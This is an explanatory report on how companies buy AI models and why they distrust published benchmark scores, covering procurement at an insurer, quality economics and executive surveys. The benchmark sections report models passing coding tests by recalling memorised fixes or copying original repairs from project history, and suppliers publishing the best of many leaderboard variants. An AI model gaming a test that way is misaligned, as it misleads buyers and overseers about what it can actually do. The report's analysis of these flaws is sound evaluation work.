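# How companies choose AI models when they distrust benchmarks

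## How a company buys an AI model

A large language model is a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and writes answers to written requests. Companies use these models to draft letters, answer customers, search documents and write software. Few companies train their own. Most pay a supplier, which sells access to a model that it or somebody else trained. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, counted about 250 models on sale in January 2025 and about 650 by December. Buyers have reason to distrust the test scores that suppliers publish, and they will find it hard to change suppliers once their staff and software depend on one.

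### What is for sale, and by which route

The simplest way to buy access to a model is through an API (application programming interface), which lets a company's own software send text to the model and get text back. Suppliers charge a quoted rate per million tokens, which are units of text that are often parts of words. According to Demirer and colleagues (three of the four work for Microsoft or Amazon, which sell model access), the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers usually cost the most, followed by the tokens of the answer and then those of the request. Text that the supplier has kept from an earlier request usually costs the least.

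A company can instead buy seats, which are subscriptions for each employee to a finished application such as ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude Enterprise. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) lists the accounting firm Deloitte as having bought Claude for 470,000 employees. A company can also get a model as part of software it already has, as with Copilot in Microsoft's office programs. The software maker then usually picks the model, and the customer decides only whether to turn the feature on.

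Demirer and colleagues call API access the most common way for companies to adopt AI. Its lead over applications looks smaller when measured by spending. Costa, who works at the IT services firm HCLTech, cites a Menlo Ventures estimate that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, including $19 billion on applications. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, which develops Claude.

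A company can get the same model in several ways, depending on what the developer allows. A closed model is available only through its developer's service or hosts the developer has chosen. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run them.

The simplest way for a company to buy a model is directly from its developer. It can also buy through a cloud company (Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure), which hosts models from several developers alongside the computing and storage it sells. An insurer that keeps its claims records on one of these clouds can often add a model to its existing agreement, which saves a lot of paperwork. Costa gives the bank Goldman Sachs as an example of a company that gets models from four developers this way.

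An aggregator gives customers access to many suppliers' models through one connection. OpenRouter, the largest, offers hundreds of models and can send each request to whichever host is cheapest or fastest. It charges a 5.5% fee when a customer buys credit. Since the customer's software connects only to OpenRouter, switching models takes little work.

The last route is self-hosting, where the company runs the model on machines it controls. Costa's example is Walmart, which built its own model. Instead of self-hosting, a company can rent an open-weight model from a specialist host such as Together AI or Groq. More than 20 hosts serve some of these models, and their prices, speeds and outage records differ. Quality can also vary between hosts of the same model. Sarantinos (2026) points out in *The Graded Kilobyte*, a proposal for a commodity market in AI output, that hosts under cost pressure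 run compressed versions of a model, and that buyers can't see when they do.

### One purchase, from shortlist to upgrade

Suppose an insurer wants a model to draft the letters that tell policyholders what a claim will pay and why. The US insurer Allstate, which sends customers 50,000 messages a day, tried a drafting tool with 50 employees before giving it to all 14,000 who investigate claims (Kell, 2025, *How Allstate's CIO is leaning on gen AI*). EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026). Nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. The insurers mostly reported buying finished tools or building on models that others had trained.

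The purchase usually starts in the business unit, here the claims department, which has the backlog and some of the budget. *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) begins its account of adoption at the same point, with someone collecting requirements, but gives that job and nearly every later decision to a single data scientist. At an insurer, more people are involved. The association of US state insurance regulators, NAIC, suggests in *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2023) a committee that may include business units, product specialists, actuaries, data scientists, underwriters, claims staff, compliance and legal. The bulletin is a template that each state adopts for itself, and 24 had done so by spring 2025, according to Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin*.

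Engineers or data scientists draw up the shortlist based on benchmarks (fixed, published sets of tasks on which models are scored), price, and which models the company's existing cloud provider offers. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that suppliers' own results may be selective or hard to compare with one another, and proposes ranking models by area of business. The rankings change a lot from one banking area to the next. A model that does well on IT management but badly on regulation and compliance can go forward with extra testing on regulation and compliance. Engineers can drop a model at this stage without much argument, and a rule set outside the team, such as a ban on sending customer data abroad, can also eliminate one.

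In the trial, the engineers might take 500 closed claims, have each shortlisted model write the letter, and ask experienced adjusters to grade the drafts. The NAIC accepts comparison with expert review as one way to validate a system. The claims department has the veto at this stage, because it gains nothing from a tool its adjusters refuse to use. Trials can also test the wrong tasks. The German insurer Allianz began its claims assistant as an experiment in late 2023 and designed it for complex claims, but staff started using it for simple jobs such as drafting emails.

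Security and legal review comes next, and it can rule out a model that everybody likes. Claims letters contain injuries, addresses and bank details. The security team asks where the supplier stores this data, for how long, who can read it and whether the supplier trains on it, and can reject the model outright. In the EU, the data protection officer can too, at least in practice. Lawyers and compliance staff consider the insurer's responsibility for the model. EIOPA's opinion of August 2025 leaves an insurer as responsible for the AI it buys as for the AI it builds, as the Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE, 2025) notes. If trade secrecy prevents the supplier from disclosing how its model works, the insurer has to rely on contract terms, audits or due diligence tests, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). According to Costa, each developer a company adds requires its own security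 review, model documentation format and data agreement. A supplier that has already passed therefore has an advantage on the next project.

Procurement and finance get involved when the contract is negotiated. NAIC wants insurers to consider asking for audit rights and for the supplier's cooperation when a regulator investigates, but only "where appropriate and available". A mid-sized insurer may not be able to get these terms from a very large supplier. Finance worries about the bill, because a per-token price is harder to budget for than a per-seat price. It depends on how long the letters are and how much the model reasons over each one. Costa reports that 79% of enterprises overran their AI budgets in the past year. Finance can cap or withhold the spending, and legal can decline to sign.

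Then the engineers connect the model to the claims system and somebody decides how closely people check its drafts. NAIC lists the extent of human involvement among the things that determine how much control an AI system needs. Allstate has given conflicting accounts of its own arrangement. Its chief information officer told the *Wall Street Journal* that claims agents still check the emails for accuracy, "but they're not writing them anymore". A company spokesperson then said that employees are responsible for drafting every email and may choose to use AI to make it clearer, as Tangermann reported in *Allstate Is Demanding We Delete These Quotes by Its Exec*. A compliance officer might well approve the second arrangement but object to the first.

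The last step, upgrading, recurs because suppliers replace their models every few months and retire old ones. The insurer's trial results may therefore describe a model that is no longer on sale. NAIC expects an insurer's AI program to cover updating and retiring models as well as adopting them. But an upgrade brings no new contract for lawyers to review. Unless the insurer has a rule requiring a wider review, the engineers are probably the only people who check the new model, and others who could veto the original purchase can't veto the upgrade.

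Senior managers can disrupt any of these steps. The research firm Gartner (2026) found what it calls unhealthy conflict, including overruled recommendations, in 68% of the teams that buy technology. It says the most urgent cause is hurried purchases, often made because a board or chief executive wanted one. Gartner also found that purchases led by a chief information officer were 2.2 times as likely to end in a high-quality deal as those led by a chief executive. This comparison calls for some caution because chief information officers are Gartner's customers, and chief executives may step in mostly when a purchase is already in trouble.

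### What the buyer can see, and when

Economists sort the qualities of a product by when the buyer can judge them. Phillip Nelson introduced this distinction in 1970 and restated it in *Advertising as Information* (1974). He separates search qualities, which a buyer can determine by inspection before paying (the style of a dress), from experience qualities, which the buyer learns through use (the taste of canned tuna). Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence qualities, which the buyer can't readily judge even afterwards. The usual examples are medical treatment and repairs. A customer whose car runs after a repair still doesn't know whether it needed the new part. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) starts from this problem.

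A buyer can check some of an AI model's qualities before purchase but learns others only through use. Speed is mostly easy to check, since an engineer can time a few hundred requests in an afternoon, although slowdowns and outages show up only over months. The supplier's website lists the price per token, but an insurer that uses the model to write letters has to produce some to learn what each finished letter costs.

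Accuracy on the insurer's own claims is harder to classify, and the literature disagrees about it. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) models a market in which people can't tell a good AI system from a bad one before they commit, but can once they have used it, which makes accuracy an experience quality. Sarantinos thinks it is largely a credence quality, because subtly wrong code or plausible false reasoning looks just like the real thing even after it arrives. (Sarantinos works at a company, Veltisto, and proposes a paid grader of models as the solution, so has some interest in the problem being serious.) For claims letters, both are partly right. An adjuster will catch a wrong sum, but a letter that cites an exclusion the policy doesn't quite contain may get past a tired adjuster, and the policyholder may accept it. The trial is meant to reveal as many of these mistakes as possible before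 the insurer signs, and it works to the extent that the graders can recognise them.

A trial is unlikely to reveal rare harmful behaviour. If a model disclosed one customer's details to another in one letter out of 10,000, a trial of 500 letters would have about a 5% chance of containing such a letter. At Allstate's volume of 50,000 messages a day, there would be five such disclosures daily, and the insurer would learn only of those that a recipient reported. Sarantinos says that safety failures may never surface, unlike quality failures, which eventually do.

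Kaltenpoth and Müller also group a buyer's defences by whether they apply before or after the contract is signed. Before signing, the buyer can test the model, and the seller can offer evidence such as documentation. Afterwards, the buyer can rely on monitoring or on incentives written into the contract. Oddly, the paper treats the model itself as the party with something to hide. Only the supplier can respond to a penalty clause, so it makes more sense to ask how each of the model's qualities affects the supplier's income.

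In Nelson's simplest case, a seller's profit is *mI*(1 + *r*) − *A*, where *m* is the margin on each sale, *I* the number of first sales, *r* the chance that a customer buys again and *A* the cost of advertising. Nelson used the formula to work out when sellers gain by advertising truthfully, but it also applies to a supplier deciding whether to improve a model. With a margin of $10, 100 first sales, a 50% chance of a repeat sale and no advertising, the profit is $1,500. If spending $1 per sale on an improvement that customers notice in use raises the chance of a repeat sale to 80%, the profit rises to $1,620.

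If the improvement reduces only rare harms that customers never observe, the chance of a repeat purchase stays at 50% and profit falls to $1,350. Any pressure towards safety then has to come through first sales, and the supplier breaks even only if the improvement wins it at least 11% more of them. That depends on security and legal reviewers asking for evidence of safety and turning away suppliers that can't show it.

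Lock-in can also make improving a model less profitable for the supplier than leaving it unchanged. A company is locked in when the money, time and risk involved in changing supplier keep it with one it would otherwise leave. If 90% of customers will come back whatever they think of the model, the supplier's profit is $1,900 without the improvement and $1,710 with it, even if every customer would notice the improvement.

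Finally, a buyer can rely on brand trust, taking the supplier's name as evidence of what it can't check. Nelson thought this was often sensible. Firms whose products bring customers back gain most from being tried, so they advertise most, and a well-known name is therefore a fair sign of a good product. In three issues of *Life* magazine from March 1972, Nelson found six brands that advertised themselves as the largest of their kind and none that advertised a lower rank. An insurer that picks the model its competitors use reasons similarly, assuming they would have switched if it were bad. That is reasonable for speed and most kinds of accuracy, provided the competitors were free to switch, but their choice is very weak evidence about harms they wouldn't have noticed either.

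## Why buyers distrust published scores

A high benchmark score brings a supplier initial sales even if its model is no better at the buyer's work. Suppliers therefore have a reason to raise their scores in whatever way is easiest, and buyers have a reason to ask how suppliers got those scores. The best evidence on this comes from coding benchmarks, where software does most of the grading and outsiders with the files can check it.

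### Faulty tests and remembered answers

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from bugs that programmers reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix without seeing the tests. It passes if its fix succeeds on the tests written for the original fix and breaks nothing that used to work. Some of the tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them and published 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Suppliers then routinely reported their models' scores on it at launch.

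In February 2026 OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of those, the tests required details of the original repair that the task never asked for. One set of tests looks for a function called get_annotation, which the bug report never mentions, so a sound repair that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for work beyond what the task described. For example, one task describes a single bug, but its tests cover all three bugs that a programmer had fixed at once.

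The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model kept failing them. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the full 500, and the true share may be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. An earlier estimate in *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, was 5–10%.

Faults like these lower scores, but contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data, raises them. The projects behind SWE-bench are public and many suppliers train on public code, so a model may have been trained on the fixes it is asked to write. OpenAI first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a setting named edit_only that the task doesn't explicitly mention, and the model's written reasoning includes a rough recollection of which software version introduced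 it. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best published score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI doesn't show that memorized material helped GPT-5.2 in all 31 cases, but memorization alone could plausibly explain a gap of a few points between two models.

To find out whether other models had the same problem, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. GPT-5 could see the answers, so in the strongest cases a second model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. GPT-5.2 reproduced one repair exactly after seeing a snippet of the bug report. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a repair and a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of another repair, including line numbers, when given only the task's ID. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks this worked on, so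 it is unknown how many points contamination added to any model's score. OpenAI competes with the makers of the other two models, but its audit also discredited its own model's result and a benchmark it had built, which makes the finding easier to believe.

### The recommended replacement

OpenAI stopped publishing SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other suppliers to report SWE-bench Pro, which sets longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew that advice less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a review of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, in which an automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code for each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken. In a parallel review, five engineers looked at each task and marked 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that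 about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

The best score on these 731 tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Anthropic published the 80.3% score for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. At that score, the model passed about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 are sound, so it must have passed at least 56 that OpenAI considers broken.

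Lenient tests can explain some of those passes. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the work. One task asks for a way to register with an invitation and no email address, yet both of its tests supply an email address. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a study at the machine learning conference ICML, reports a similar problem in SWE-bench, where about one in five repairs that count as solved are wrong. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve, a company launching a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, checked a sample of SWE-bench Pro results and found the wrong verdict in roughly a third.

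Copying may also explain some results on SWE-Bench Pro. In the original set-up, the model could search the project's full version history, including the repair it was supposed to write. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a patch that hides the history and blocks access to GitHub, where the projects are kept, but warns that the official version may still lack such protection. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, found some models copying repairs this way, and that it dropped the benchmark before OpenAI did.

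By late 2026 suppliers were citing other tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it cited Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that models complete by typing commands into a computer. For GPT-6.2 in November it cited FrontierCode 2.0 (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026). FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin that runs on suppliers' models. The benchmark tests whether the people who maintain a project would accept the model's change. Cognition keeps the tasks secret, and a model that looks up the original repair scores zero.

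These rules deal with several of the faults in SWE-bench, but because the tasks are secret, outsiders can't audit them as they audited SWE-bench Pro. FrontierCode is also much harder. Claude Fable 5, which scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, scored 29.3% on an earlier version of FrontierCode at the June launch.

Benchmarks now change so fast that buyers can hardly compare scores over time. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists eight versions of its combined coding score between May and November 2026. DeepSWE replaced SWE-bench Pro in June and was removed in October, and Terminal-Bench went from version 2.0 to 4.1. An insurer that compared the index's June and November scores would be comparing results from different tests under the same name.

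### Publishing the best of many tries

Even a sound test can mislead if suppliers choose which results to show. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model. The gap between two scores predicts how often voters will prefer one model to the other. With a 100-point lead, the higher-rated model should win about 64% of the time.

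*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 suppliers. In a sample from January to March 2025, the researchers found unreleased models competing under private names. Meta had 27 of them shortly before its Llama 4 release and Google had 10, while academic labs had none. Arena let these suppliers test many variants, keep the one they preferred and withdraw the rest without publishing their scores. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which sells models and enters them in Arena, as the paper discloses.

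Testing several variants and publishing only the best score helps a supplier even if none of the variants is better than the others. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so it lands somewhat above or below the model's true level. Suppose a supplier enters ten equally good variants whose scores are independent and normally distributed. Each score has a 93.3% chance of falling below the point 1.5 standard deviations above the true level. The chance that all ten do is 0.933^10, or about 50%, so the best score is above that point about half the time. On average, the best of ten scores is 1.54 standard deviations above the true level, and the best of 27 is about 2.0 above it.

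Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real leaderboard. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about plus or minus 21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard deviation is about 11 points, so a supplier could expect to gain roughly 17 points by entering ten identical copies and keeping the best score, or 22 points with 27 copies. They then entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had done well on different internal tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. A 38-point gap means that voters would prefer the higher-scoring version only about 55% of the time.

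The paper also simulates a supplier whose variants average 1,200 points, but the results are harder to use because it reports them in two ways. In one place ten variants add about 100 points to the best score, and in another 20 variants add about 50. By the same arithmetic, the first result requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. The second looks more realistic given the gaps in the live experiment. Either way, a weaker family of models can overtake a stronger one when only the weaker family's supplier gets several tries.

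Suppliers that don't know about Arena's private testing can't use it to try several versions of a model and release the best. Suppliers that do use it could fairly say that any company does the same with its products. When the versions really differ, picking the winner gives customers a model that voters like more, and the part of the gain that came from luck should fade if Arena keeps collecting votes after the release. Singh and colleagues also point out that Arena doesn't guarantee that the version on the leaderboard is the one customers can reach through the API.

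Training on Arena's data can also raise a model's score without making it much more useful elsewhere, which for a buyer is much like contamination. Suppliers that enter more models, and whose models Arena shows more often, receive more user requests to train on. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test resembling Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other kinds of task barely improved.

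Cohere's researchers raised some of these concerns with Arena in November 2024. The following month, Arena published a policy that committed it to showing models at a consistent rate. Early in 2025, the researchers still found that Arena had put some OpenAI and Google models into as many as 34% of a day's contests, compared with at most 3.3% for models from the startup Reka. They asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a supplier can test at once, perhaps to three.

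### The buyer's task and the buyer's software

Even a benchmark with sound tests, no contamination and complete reporting measures performance on tasks other than the buyer's own. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix bugs in 12 Python projects, so an insurer whose claims system is written in another language learns only a little from its scores about how well a model would maintain that system, and almost nothing about how well it would write claims letters. Psychologists call this a question of validity, meaning whether a test measures what people use it to measure.

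Averages can make the problem worse. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines many tests into one number, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads it. But GPT-6.2 Astra does better at scientific research tasks and 3D design, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and Claude Fable 5.2 does better at factual knowledge. A buyer would need to weight the tests by how much each ability matters to its own work. After its first coding audit, OpenAI suggested having experts in a field write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade them, which is close to what a company does when it runs a private test.

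A model's performance also depends on the software a buyer runs it in, which controls what the model sees, which tools it can use, how long it can work and when it should stop. Engineers call the part that runs an agent its harness. Artificial Analysis's coding index ranks combinations of a model, a harness and a reasoning setting, because all three change the result. A company that connects the same model to its own system may do better or worse than any entry in the index.

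A top score may also come from settings that few companies would pay for. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the model's leading score at its maximum reasoning setting, where an average task in the index took 44 minutes and cost $26.54. That was the highest cost among the 73 models ranked. An insurer sending thousands of letters a day would probably choose a cheaper setting, and the leading score doesn't measure how well the model performs there.

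Safety filters create another difference between the model and the service. Anthropic's Fable models often refuse requests that touch on biology or hacking, and the service can pass these to a less capable model. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), by the testing company Vals AI, reports that the service did this in 23 of 267 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.0% with the substitute's work included and 79.0% when Vals AI counted those runs as failures. Neither figure would help an insurer estimate how often its own letters, which describe injuries and illnesses, would set off a filter.

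*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* adds that switching the filters off for the test doesn't help, because the public can't use the version that was scored. If the filters stay on, Anthropic can adjust them the day after the test. OpenAI ran into the same difficulty when it compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, and had to note that Fable's published result left out nine tasks that a substitute model had handled.

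### What the scores can still rule out

The day after OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, the software vendor Hyrax published *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), which argued that every purchase based on the benchmark that year rested on defective data. That is true, but whether the defects could have changed a decision depends on how far apart the models' scores were.

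By the engineers' higher count, 249 of the 731 tasks are broken. If every one of them wrongly favoured the same model, the gap between two models would shift by 34 points. A model that scores 80% would still be ahead of one that scores 23%, but faulty marking alone could have produced any of the gaps between the June scores of Claude Opus 4.8 (69.2%), GPT-5.5 (58.6%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (54.2%). The real distortion is surely much smaller, since both models face the same bad tests. The calculation also leaves out copied or remembered answers, which can raise scores on sound tasks too.

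Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Intelligence Index, against a median of 40 among comparable models. Just below it, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59 and GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57. The choice of tests or settings can easily shift a score by one or two points, so an insurer has little reason to prefer one of these three based on the index. Some tests can no longer separate the best models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill.

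A gap of 25 points across many different tests is much less likely than a small gap to come from luck, contamination or selective reporting. Public scores therefore work best as a first filter, such as for cutting 74 models down to five or six. A model far below the median on every test is unlikely to be the best at drafting claims letters, so the insurer loses little by leaving it out of the trial.

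## What executives say decides the choice

After buyers use public scores to cut the list to five or six models, they need some other reason to prefer one. Since 2024, investors, polling firms and trade publications have regularly asked them what that reason is.

Two venture capital firms run the best-known surveys, partly to attract founders. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) owns part of OpenAI. Menlo Ventures led one of Anthropic's funding rounds and joined a later $3.5 billion round (Gülen, 2025, *Anthropic leads enterprise LLMs with 32% market share*). OpenAI leads in the latest a16z survey, and Anthropic leads in Menlo's.

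### Accuracy comes first, but price may decide

In spring 2025 a16z surveyed 100 chief information officers in 15 industries and spoke to more than two dozen buyers. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability. One executive said that "for most tasks, all the models perform well enough now", which makes price matter more. Companies usually preferred the most advanced models with well-known names for applications that were highly visible or where performance was critical, but they often chose on cost alone for simpler or internal jobs. An insurer that bought this way would pay for a famous model to write to policyholders and use a cheap one to sort incoming post.

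The same executives increasingly used public leaderboards as a first filter. Wang and colleagues compare leaderboards such as LM Arena, a voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, to Gartner's Magic Quadrant, a chart that sorts the suppliers in a software market into four boxes. Buyers still relied on their own tests, golden sets (collections of a company's own cases with approved answers) and developers' opinions. One said, "It's hard to pick without really trialing things and getting employee feedback."

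A filter can still do harm, because a model it removes never reaches the trial. When Cohere's researchers entered two identical models in the Arena, four others ranked between them. An insurer that tried only the top few models could test one copy and exclude the other.

Menlo Ventures (2025), by contrast, concluded that July that buyers change models for performance rather than price. Between 30 June and 10 July, it surveyed 150 technical leaders who were building AI applications, at companies with at least 5,000 employees and at startups that had raised at least $5 million. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users were on Claude Sonnet 4, and the share on Claude Sonnet 3.5 had dropped from 83% to 16%. But Anthropic charged the same per token for both models, so users didn't have to choose between quality and price when they upgraded.

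In the largest survey, *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), the polling firm Morning Consult questioned 3,003 US managers between 21 and 24 July 2026. They included 500 at companies with 5,000 or more employees. Morning Consult asked which factors were very important in deciding whether to keep or change an AI platform. At the largest companies, 78% named accuracy and quality, 75% named security, privacy and data handling, and 73% named legal, risk and compliance requirements. Total cost came eighth of 12 factors, at 52%.

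Morning Consult also asked about changes companies had already made, so the answers are a little closer to real decisions. Among the largest companies that had changed their AI set-up in the past year, 49% cited better quality as a major reason, 48% cited security, privacy or data governance, and 22% cited lower cost.

These answers are compatible with a16z's finding that price has become more important. Respondents who rate each factor separately can call all 12 very important. A factor can also be very important without deciding which model a company buys. Suppose the insurer requires that adjusters accept 95% of a model's draft letters, and three models meet that requirement at 4, 9 and 20 cents a letter. The claims manager can honestly say that accuracy matters most, but the insurer will probably still buy the 4-cent model. A supplier whose model already meets the requirement gains nothing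 from making it more accurate unless the insurer raises the requirement.

Price may be becoming more important. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 23% of companies named the cost per million tokens as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure in September 2026, up from 11% in August. An increase that large in one month is probably due in part to differences in who responded.

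### What "security and safety" covers

Menlo's 2024 survey suggests that safety helps sell AI models. Menlo surveyed 600 IT decision-makers at companies with 50 or more employees (Newsio, *Business spending on AI surged 500% this year to $13.8 billion*, 2024). The most common reason they gave for moving to a new model was "security and safety considerations", at 46%, followed by price at 44%, performance at 42% and expanded capabilities at 41% (quoted in Willison, 2024).

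The four reasons were practically tied. Even if the 600 respondents had been a random sample, chance alone could have moved each figure by about four points. But Menlo's own account of the year stresses capability. It says some companies moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude had become the state of the art.

The bigger difficulty is that the phrase covers two separate concerns. One is data protection, meaning what the supplier does with the buyer's information, which the security team reviews before a purchase. The other is the model's own behaviour, such as inventing a policy exclusion, disclosing one customer's injuries to another or, when it works as an agent, taking a step nobody authorised. A security officer who rejects a supplier for keeping claims letters too long and a claims manager who gives up on a model that invents exclusions could both tick Menlo's box.

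When other surveys spell the option out, it is mostly about data:

- Kong (2025), which sells software for managing API traffic, found that 31% of respondents named "security and data privacy compliance" as their top factor in choosing a model supplier.
- The analyst firm Futurum lists "data handling and privacy controls" second among the criteria for choosing an AI vendor, at 51%, ahead of price at 45%.
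- Morning Consult's second-ranked factor is security, privacy and data handling.

For *16 Changes to the Way Enterprises Are Building and Buying Generative AI* (Wang and Xu, 2024), a16z spoke to dozens of large companies and surveyed 70 more leaders. Many companies bought models through their existing cloud provider because they trusted it with their data more than they trusted the developers of closed models. Executives who preferred open-weight models often gave "control" as the reason, by which they meant both keeping proprietary data secure and understanding why a model produces a given output, though only the second concerns the model's behaviour.

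When those executives did talk about safety, they mentioned it together with hallucination, a model's tendency to state false things confidently. They also feared public embarrassment like Air Canada's, after its chatbot misinformed a customer about a refund. Their most common response was to keep AI on internal work or have an employee check its output before a customer saw it. This protects customers, but it gives companies no reason to choose a model that hallucinates less, except perhaps that they could employ fewer checkers.

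The surveys probably capture some model behaviour under accuracy, since a manager who wants accurate output wants fewer invented exclusions. Rare or hidden harms are harder to place, because none of the leading criteria covers a model that misleads its user, helps a fraudster or exceeds its instructions. The 46% is therefore weak evidence that buyers choose suppliers for how their models behave.

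### Known names

Buyers also say they trust companies they already know. In January 2026 a16z published a survey of 100 executives, all vice-presidents or higher, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) report in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* that 65% preferred to buy from established software companies when these had an AI product. The executives cited trust, integration with existing systems and simpler procurement. This preference concerns applications, so a company that follows it often leaves the choice of model to Microsoft or another software maker.

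Model developers are becoming familiar names too. About 80% of the companies were comfortable getting models directly from the developer, up from about 40% in March 2024. In the 2025 survey, many chief information officers said they had bought ChatGPT for their staff because employees already loved it and it was "the brand name they know."

Other evidence, some of it also from a16z, goes against a simple preference for incumbents. Buyers who favoured companies built around AI told a16z in 2025 that their main reason was faster innovation. In *2025*, Menlo's third annual report on the market, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimate that startups took 63% of company spending on AI applications that year, up from 36% the year before. Both firms make their money from startups, so a16z's 65% for incumbents goes against its interest, while Menlo's 63% suits its own. Both findings could be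 right, since a company can prefer incumbents and still buy from a startup when the incumbent has nothing comparable.

Buyers may also rely on a known name when they have no time to test a product. Mallun Yen, whose venture firm Operator Collective invests in business software, surveyed 123 senior managers. In *Your enterprise customers don't know how to buy AI*, Yen (2026) reports that a third of them said their main obstacle was lacking the capacity to research and test new tools. Respondents complained of too many options with similar messaging, and 69% of the tools they named came up only once. Yen adds that trusted referrals still help vendors reach buyers.

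Buyers were more demanding in an April 2025 survey of 1,169 business decision-makers by G2, a website where customers review business software. Most companies had set stricter requirements for AI software than for other technology, Supply Chain Dive reports, and nearly half of the buyers at large companies had changed software providers to get better AI features. More than two-thirds would pay extra for AI if the vendor could show its value. That condition is hard to enforce, because about 70% of Yen's respondents didn't measure what AI did for them. G2 benefits when buyers shop around, so it has some interest in the result.

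### Adding a supplier or replacing one

Buyers of models report much less switching than G2's respondents did for software in general. In Menlo's July 2025 survey of 150 people, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier in the past year, 23% had kept the same model and 11% (about 16 people) had changed supplier.

Far more companies add AI suppliers than drop them. In a16z's January 2026 survey, 81% used three or more model families, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, up from 68% in a survey less than a year earlier. That figure includes families in testing as well as in production (regular use for real work), so even one engineer's experiment can count. A Harris Poll of 600 chief information officers found that 81% expected to rely on two or more suppliers in 2026. Dataiku, which commissioned the poll, sells software for building AI systems on several suppliers' models. Among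 the largest companies in Morning Consult's survey, 44% had added at least one AI platform in the past year and only 5% had reduced the number they used.

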